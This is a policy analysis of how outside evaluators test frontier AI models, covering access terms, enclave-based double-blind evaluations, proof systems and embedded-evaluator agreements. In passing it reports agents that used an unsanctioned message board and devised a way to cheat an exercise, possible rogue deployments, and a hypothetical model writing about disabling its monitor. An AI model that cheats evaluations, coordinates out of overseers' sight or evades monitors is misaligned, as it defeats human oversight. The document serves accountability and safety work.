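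Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, but a developer that reads the logs learns what the tests contain. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the company from observing or influencing the tests. One compromise is for the developer to see how much data leaves the system, while an independent reviewer holds the prompts.

Even with everything in the table, the evaluator should not sign the original claim. To show readers what the finding covers, they could say that they found no deception in the tasks they tested, even when they steered the model to treat the tests as real, and no sign of it in the checkpoints and training samples they examined.

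### Gaps to look for in the agreement

A developer can promise "pre-release access" and then provide only a filtered model or forbid fine-tuning. Outside testers of early Gemini models and GPT-4 worked under limits like these. Such limits prevent evaluators from establishing how dangerous a model would be if someone removed its safeguards. The agreement should specify the exact model version, which safeguards will be off, and who can fine-tune the model.

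Generous access can also be useless if evaluators have too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run tests they already have, but not design new ones or repeat those that failed. The evaluation period should start when the access works, and restart if the developer changes the model substantially. If the release date cannot move, access to token probabilities can save some time. An evaluator might need thousands of attempts to see an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries, but could estimate its likelihood from the probabilities much sooner.

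The developer may also decide what the evaluator can investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, notes in a post of the same title that OpenAI defined the relevant period as July 7 to 13.

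The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and that the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole exercise within four hours. METR also says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. But these terms gave the investigators little chance to find out whether agents had behaved similarly in June, or why they behaved this way. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, METR believes a thorough investigation of such questions would require independent researchers to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents.

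An evaluator should be able to add questions as the evidence comes in and should publish a list of what they asked for and did not get. If a developer refuses a request without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow.

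## How to run an evaluation inside a hardware enclave

Structured access keeps a model's weights on the developer's computers, but the developer can read the test questions as they arrive, and the evaluator must trust the developer about which model answered them. A hardware enclave, an isolated area of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's operator, can address both problems. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, so the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the weights.

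Both the company and the evaluator have good reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a leading commercial model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a company may want to keep the weights even from some of its own staff. Evaluators' test questions often leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found signs of this in roughly half of 31 models. A contract or a promise not to keep logs reduces this danger, but a file can still end up in a training set by accident. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be classified or dangerous in themselves.

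### From agreed code to agreed output

Suppose a government institute wants to test a developer's unreleased model on 500 secret biology questions. The steps below combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with one from Cambridge, which *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes in more cryptographic detail.

1. Both sides agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, grades the answers and outputs a score. Each side writes its part using a dummy version of the other's material, such as a toy model that accepts the same inputs. Then both approve the whole program.
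2. One side supplies the machine and starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
3. The processor signs these hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. This signed proof is called remote attestation. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expected. It also supplies a fresh random number for the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
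4. Each side encrypts its material and sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open. The enclave created the lock for this purpose when it started, and the signed report vouches for it.
5. The test runs. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
6. The agreed output leaves, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key. The two sides have already decided whether one or both of them receive the score.

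The side that supplies the machine can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special powers over it.

Agreeing on the program is hard because the code may be secret too. The software that runs a model can reveal how the developer built it. Trask and colleagues let either side hide parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot read, because the hidden parts cannot send the evaluator's questions out.

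Reviewers also need to consider what the output reveals. Full transcripts would show the developer the questions, and a model's activations on thousands of inputs could help someone copy the model. An enclave enforces whatever the parties agreed to, even if the agreement was careless. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, explains that attestation shows which code the machine loaded but not whether that code is correct.

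### What each side still has to trust

| Who | What they must do | Who suffers if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Keep their signing keys secret and write sound firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect | Both sides |
| The company that houses the machine | Leave the hardware alone | Both, unless one of them owns the machine |
| The service that checks the signed report | Check it honestly | Both sides |
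| Each side's code reviewers | Notice any way for secrets to leak | Their own side |
| The developer | Upload the model it says it is testing | The evaluator |
| The evaluator | Ask fair questions and grade them properly | The developer |

A matching hash is useful only if someone knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and so an identical hash. Without them, an evaluator can tell that the software has not changed since the last check, but not whether it was built from the published code.

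The last row of the table could cause arguments, because a developer that gets a bad score cannot read the questions to check whether the test was good. Developers already complain that outsiders run tests badly. The two sides could appoint a neutral specialist to read the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

### The pilots so far

The first trial between two organizations took place in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, organized it with the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, in Microsoft's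 cloud. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its dataset, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

The main result was that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the five-question test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal, because neither side had real secrets at stake.

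Schnabl and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025, though without an outside developer or auditor. They put Llama-3.1-8B, a public model from Meta, through three benchmarks of 500 prompts each, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic language. They used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPU (the type of processor that normally runs AI models), so they had to compress the model and run it on an ordinary processor. In the enclave, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave probably didn't cause the drop, since the same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside it.

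The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on the GPU. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but its price table shows that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and later pilots avoided it.

The Cambridge design also records every result in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. A complete log would make it harder for developers to test many versions and report only the best.

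In the summer of 2026 Google allowed the first test with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap and which Google had been selling for about a year. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these prompts. The auditing institute AVERI ran them in an enclave on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

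Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot showed that two organizations can protect real secrets this way, but it gave the public no information about whether the model is safe.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper describes limits to this claim. Google found it too much work to rewrite its software using only public components, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the operating system's builds, because each one needs Google's private signing keys. Google's own services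 also signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which is reasonable for a first attempt. But because Google was the developer, owned the machine and checked the attestation report, AVERI had to trust it far more than the design intends.

### How much slower, and how large a model

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, a figure from Nvidia. Independent measurements vary a good deal.

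| Source | Hardware | Model | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | Language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 3% in typical use |
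| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | Qwen3.5-397B | 2–11% |

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot, so its figures are probably the best guide to how much the enclave slowed the pilot. (The paper's gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% differ from the table's because the paper divides by the slower speed and the table divides by the faster one.) *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a smaller slowdown on the H100, and it shrank as the workload grew.

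In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and traced the worst slowdowns to software settings. Encryption adds a small delay each time the main processor sends the GPU an instruction, and standard software sends a great many. Short answers were slowed more than long ones. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14% of its speed on answers of 256 tokens and close to 1% on answers of 2,048, so a multiple-choice test would be among the evaluations slowed most. Training a model on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, which suggests that an evaluator could also fine-tune a model inside an enclave with a tolerable slowdown. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but they compared the same machine with protection on and off and published unfavorable results as well as favorable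 ones.

Even a 40% slowdown would add little to the cost of most evaluations, because specialists' time is much more expensive than computing. Model size is the more serious constraint. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest model with a measured slowdown is Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters and ran on one machine with eight GPUs. Phala's sales page, *Kimi K2.6* (2026), advertises a larger Chinese model running inside a GPU enclave, with a trillion parameters according to VentureBeat (2026). But anyone can download Kimi K2.6, so the service protects customers' prompts rather than secret weights.

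The biggest closed models may need to run across several machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that arrangement, but they explain why encryption makes it harder. Trask and colleagues name it as their next step. In 2024 the OpenMined team warned that the timing of messages between machines in a large cluster could reveal something about how a developer built its model.

### Proof without trusted hardware

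Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a sort of cryptographic seal on the weights that reveals nothing about them and prevents the developer from changing them unnoticed. The developer then supplies each answer with a proof that the sealed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and forging one is practically impossible.

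Generating the proofs takes a great deal of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an existing system, on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Proving one run took 388.3 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. At that rate, proving one run for each of the 1,500 prompts in the Cambridge test would take almost a week, even though Llama-2-7B is far smaller than any frontier model.

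Newer systems have not closed this gap. *NanoZK* (2026) breaks the work into separate proofs for each layer, but its timings are for models no larger than the smallest GPT-2. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses the more ambitious task of proving how a developer trained a model. It reports times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but calculates them by adding up timings for individual operations on made-up data. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much lighter protocol that seals a computation in 5.8 milliseconds and checks it in 12.44. It is this fast because it replaces standard cryptographic guarantees with an assumption, backed by experiments, that different computations leave distinguishable traces inside the model.

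A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't hide the questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them, so an institute with classified questions would still need an enclave. The proof would suit a developer that wants to convince the public of its score on a known test.

### Where the guarantee weakens

An operator who can physically open the machine is much harder to keep out than one who attacks through software. The design in the AMD guide assumes that the company running the machine may attack it through software, but that the company hosting it will not physically attack the hardware, although the two are usually the same company. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes ways to attest facts about large models, also leaves physical attacks out of scope and notes that indirect leaks, for example through timing, are common.

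*Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites published attacks that extract the keys used for attestation, and points out that a signed report contains no evidence of where the machine is. An operator could therefore present a valid report while running the test on hardware it has tampered with. The paper proposes adding a second signature from a known cloud company to show that the machine is in that company's data center. This would help an evaluator only if the cloud company is independent of the developer. When cheating would be very valuable, the evaluator and developer should use a third company's data center. A developer that already rents computers from such a company would find it hard to object.

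Enclaves also suit known tests better than open-ended investigation. An evaluator who notices something strange may want to write a new experiment, which the other side has to approve. If each approval took 27 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, 40 follow-up experiments would need 18 hours of joint meetings. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time. The evaluator can avoid some of this by getting approval for a general program that accepts any prompt. But then the developer cannot see whether someone is misusing a model that has no safeguards, so it would probably want the program to limit the number of prompts.

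An enclave prevents the swapped answers that auditors in Goyal and colleagues' experiments struggled to detect. But it tests whatever weights the developer uploads, so it cannot show that customers get the same model. Schnabl and colleagues' design addresses this by also running the public version of the model in an enclave, which would start only if the hash of its weights matched the audited model's. Each user would receive a signed proof with the answer.

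Parts of this already exist commercially. Microsoft runs a service that publishes which model, software and system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), and Anthropic has published its own technical approach. But a developer would have to move its whole service into enclaves and repeat the audit whenever it changed the weights. For models used only inside the company, an auditor would need to check the hash on the company's own systems.

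An enclave also gives evaluators no way to interview staff about why the team dropped a test, or what people did when they saw alarming reasoning during training.

### Which refusals this removes

An enclave benefits the evaluator at least as much as the developer. Structured access already protects the developer's weights, but the enclave also protects the evaluator's questions, which removes the evaluator's own reason to refuse. Isaac and colleagues expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government bodies.

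For developers, the main benefit is that an evaluator's program can use a model's internals without showing them to anyone. For example, a lie detector could read the activations inside the enclave and release only its score. That would ease much of the worry about trade secrets and make white-box access easier to grant. Charnock and colleagues suggest that their deepest access level may become suitable once tools like this can support it. The three pilots only gave models prompts and collected answers, so they did not test this use of internals.

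Enclaves do little about a developer's other reasons for withholding access. Enclave evaluations currently take more staff time than ordinary tests, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A developer that fears bad results can still insist that only it receives the score, so the contract has to give the evaluator the results and the right to publish them.

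Enclaves are good enough to use now for evaluations with a fixed set of questions and a model that fits on one machine, preferably on hardware the developer does not own. They are unproven for the largest closed models. Nvidia's new Rubin system should help because it extends encryption across a whole rack of processors. A shortage of skills is another obstacle. In an industry survey that VentureBeat reported, 84% of organizations had difficulty validating attestations and 75% said a lack of skills held them back.

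An evaluator who needs results this year should therefore ask for an enclave test of a smaller or older model, and use ordinary structured access for the newest one. The two sides can later reuse most of the approved code. If a developer says it can't expose its model's internals, the evaluator can offer a program that releases only a score. A developer that still refuses should be able to name the part of its software that prevents the test, as Google did, and say how long the work would take.

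## How to write and check the terms for embedded evaluators

An enclave can run a test, but an evaluator who wants to know why a team abandoned a test has to ask the people involved. Embedded evaluators can do this because they work inside a developer's offices or systems under agreed terms. They also depend on the developer for their desks, their laptops and many of their answers. Unless a law gives them a right to be there, the agreement determines what they can learn and how much of it they can publish. (The next section covers bills that would put evaluators inside companies.)

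### From a joint study to public pledges

METR tried out many of the current terms in the Frontier Risk Report, its early 2026 study of four companies. The companies gave METR access to models and to unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its unpublished facts could be made public. METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to stop.

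The companies could redact or anonymize anything unpublished about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details disappeared without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any company could leave without METR announcing it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

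Amodei's September pledge went much further. In the passage that Gyges criticized, Amodei proposed that every frontier company host evaluators on an ongoing basis. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other companies. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz.

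Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company can partner with an evaluator and still show that evaluator very little.

An open letter published on September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out what would make embedded evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It asks for at least:

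- evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company, and whose pay does not depend on what they find
- several evaluation organizations in each company, with different expertise and the freedom to say where they disagree
- public methods, findings and terms, with a time limit on redactions and a short list of reasons for them
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
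- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders

Employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity. All three organizations evaluate AI companies' models, so they would benefit from better terms. But the conditions are specific enough to compare with what the companies later agreed to.

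### What the companies agreed to

The six-person METR team that Anthropic announced on October 15 has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

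| Agreement | What the evaluators examine | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, flagged behavior |
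| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the quality of its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that appear inside a model during training | The model's internals, analyzed with Goodfire's software |

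(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful results.)

METR's two assessments at OpenAI were still partly plans when OpenAI announced them. Within the chosen training run, METR would set its own priorities and design follow-up experiments, so it would not be limited to a fixed list of questions as the Hugging Face investigation was. Goodfire, by contrast, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

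Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the best public account of any of these contracts. The table below takes Anthropic's terms mainly from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

| Clause | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
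| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Researchers can explain things to Apollo, but it needs more before it can publish what they say |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information for Apollo; intellectual property and other non-public information for Transluce |
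| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a board committee |
| Refused requests | Anthropic could decline requests during the assessment METR published in November | Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined |

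Anthropic's terms are better on redaction because a list fixed in advance gives the evaluator a basis for disputing a proposed cut. The phrase "other non-public information" in Transluce's agreement covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees, so OpenAI could ask to remove almost any piece of evidence.

Transluce's terms are better on refused requests. If Transluce asks for 20 sets of test results and gets 12, readers will learn about the other eight and how their absence affected the conclusions. The right to disclose refusals does not harm a developer whose refusals are reasonable, so every agreement should include it.

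Each Transluce employee who takes part also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer needs some power to screen visitors, since one with deep access could steal a model. But a company could stretch "conflict of interest" to exclude its critics. An evaluator should ask for a written reason for every rejection and the right to publish how many people the company turned down.

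Under its agreement, Transluce can appeal as far as the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. People with some authority over the company will therefore see the evidence even if the public does not. But the committee is part of the organization being assessed, and outsiders may never find out whether it acted.

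### Whether OpenAI's access is "employee-like"

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An employee who notices something odd in a transcript can usually open the next file or ask a colleague, but Transluce has to make a request, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A one-week delay would take up a sixth of the six-week assessment.

The restriction on internal-only models is more serious, because such models are a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in that model, it can tell the company and the committee, but it cannot publish the result.

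Mowshowitz thinks the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments without mentioning the pledge, and he took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He also says that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI responds in its announcement that access depends on what each evaluation needs, and that evaluators get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. It also calls these agreements a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

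OpenAI's argument is reasonable for any single assessment. Transluce can judge the quality of a deception test without seeing every product's source code. But an evaluator with access to one training run can't tell whether another run went worse, and can't request a record without knowing or guessing that it exists. Altman promised general access like an employee's. The critics are right that OpenAI has so far granted something different, access to selected material for selected questions, even if the pilots turn out to be useful.

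### What an evaluator can do with a conversation

Employees may tell an embedded evaluator things that no document records. Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how the missing attestation limits the conclusions.

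Suppose an engineer mentions that a model twice wrote about disabling its monitor, and that the team then trained it to stop writing such things. Apollo could look for the two episodes in the training records and publish them if it found them. Otherwise, it could ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say only that the company had declined to confirm something relevant to whether anyone could detect subversive reasoning.

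The rule helps readers somewhat, because an engineer can misremember and a formal statement is harder for a company to disown later than a casual remark. Attestations also address a weakness of earlier reviews. After examining an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR warned that it had taken many of the company's statements on trust, and that its methods would not have held up if a developer had tried to game the review.

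But the rule also gives OpenAI a way to keep an embarrassing fact out of a report when the only evidence is what someone said. Requesting an attestation may also reveal who spoke, a risk that matters more since OpenAI dismissed a researcher, by his account over how he communicated with METR. The rule would be safer if the evaluator could request an attestation without naming anyone, the company had to respond within a set number of days, and silence counted as a refusal. The evaluator should also get a written copy of the rules on what staff can discuss.

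Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions and limitations publicly "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This right will probably matter most when the findings look reassuring, because readers need to know whether the evaluators found no problem or could not look for one.

### Redactions that readers can assess

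Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI redact something only because it is unfavorable. The rule is good but hard to enforce, because most unfavorable evidence inside an AI company is also confidential. For example, a developer that wants to hide a failed safety test can truthfully say that the test's design is a trade secret.

The evaluator can help by judging each redaction separately. METR (2026) did this in its March review of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, might sabotage its users or developer. Anthropic made five redactions and gave a reason for each. Four were for "intellectual property protection", and METR thought this label appropriate, although one of the passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The fifth was for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a second reason. METR judged that publishing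 any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

Readers still had to trust METR's judgment, but they knew how many passages were missing, why Anthropic had removed them, and whether someone who had read them agreed with the removals. An agreement can require these disclosures with little added burden. It can also require the company to suggest a substitute for each passage it removes, such as a range in place of an exact figure or a description of a test without its questions.

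METR's November assessment of AI-accelerated research tested this approach under harder conditions. It ran from August 12 to October 29, starting before Anthropic announced the new terms, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found that some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

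Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help rivals, which is a stronger reason than most because the assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving. But METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". When the subject is itself a trade secret, better wording will not solve this problem, so the agreement should let a second independent evaluator read the full version and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

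### Money, friends and politics

An evaluator with complete access can still be too close to the company. Donations allow METR to do its risk assessments without payment. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a developer can't threaten its income, though it can still threaten its access.

Other evaluators have more complicated interests. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. The two companies have a commercial partnership, so it is hard to see how Accenture meets the open letter's condition on other significant business.

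Previous collaboration creates a less obvious conflict. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of its tasks in the pilot is to assess whether training encourages models to subvert their developers. Apollo knows the subject unusually well because of the earlier work, but it may also have to judge methods it helped OpenAI improve. Accountants face strict limits on auditing their own work for this reason. Apollo could assign that part of the assessment to people who did not take part in the earlier projects.

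Personal ties are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks many METR staff would have to step aside under similar rules. The field is so small that banning such ties completely might leave few people able to do the work. A more practical rule would require evaluators to tell their own organization about close relationships, stay out of decisions that affect friends or partners, and wait a year before taking a job at a company they have assessed.

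Disclosure will not satisfy everyone. Gyges thought the suggestion that METR could check Anthropic looked like an attempt to evade oversight. A politician who believes that safety groups and AI companies want the same regulations may distrust any evaluator from that community, however it earns its money. It is probably best to use several evaluators from different backgrounds and let them publish their disagreements, as the open letter proposes. OpenAI chose four evaluators but gave each a different subject, so they will have few chances to contradict one another.

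### How to check whether access was enough

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. An evaluator who bases an access request on a claim can check afterwards whether they would have seen evidence against it if the claim were false. The first column of the table below lists the four claims from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), and the other columns give examples of what could disprove them.

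| Developer's claim | Evidence against it | Where an evaluator would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Tasks that rewarded a model for getting around a monitor | Training tasks, scoring rules and records of fixes |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A test in which the model disables a safeguard | The model itself, with enough time and tools |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | One real attempt | Complete logs, including sessions nobody monitored |
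| Someone would detect subversive reasoning | A harmful action with nothing suspicious in the written reasoning | Raw chains of thought compared with actions |

In describing the first stage of Apollo's assessment, OpenAI mentions monitoring systems and flagged behavior. Flagged cases alone could not support the third claim, because they would exclude any attempt the monitors missed. Apollo would also need a random sample of sessions that no monitor flagged, and even finding no attempts in that sample could not prove that there were never any.

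Two evaluators can estimate how many incidents they are missing by searching the same records separately and comparing their lists, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one finds 12 incidents and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the first one's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both evaluators are likely to miss an incident that is well hidden.

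Another useful check is to compare the private evidence with the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the three METR researchers to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

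Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training, so the finding may not hold for the next model. They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples made the company look worse than the public version did. Evaluators should therefore always state whether the redacted material, taken as a whole, is more or less reassuring than what the public can read. Such a statement is unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

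Access to a company's evidence helps an evaluator less when the evidence is poor. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw additional unpublished material, but found that Anthropic's survey of its staff had too small a sample, unsuitable framing and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

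METR published the original review beside a later one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to use the original. This is worth copying because when an evaluator finds a mistake and the company corrects it before publication, a reader who sees only the final version will think the company's work was better than it was.

The November assessment had much deeper access and still produced no firm measurement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October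 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main benchmark analysis put Anthropic's rate of progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up overall progress by the same factor, because staff can still have to wait just as long for training runs to finish.

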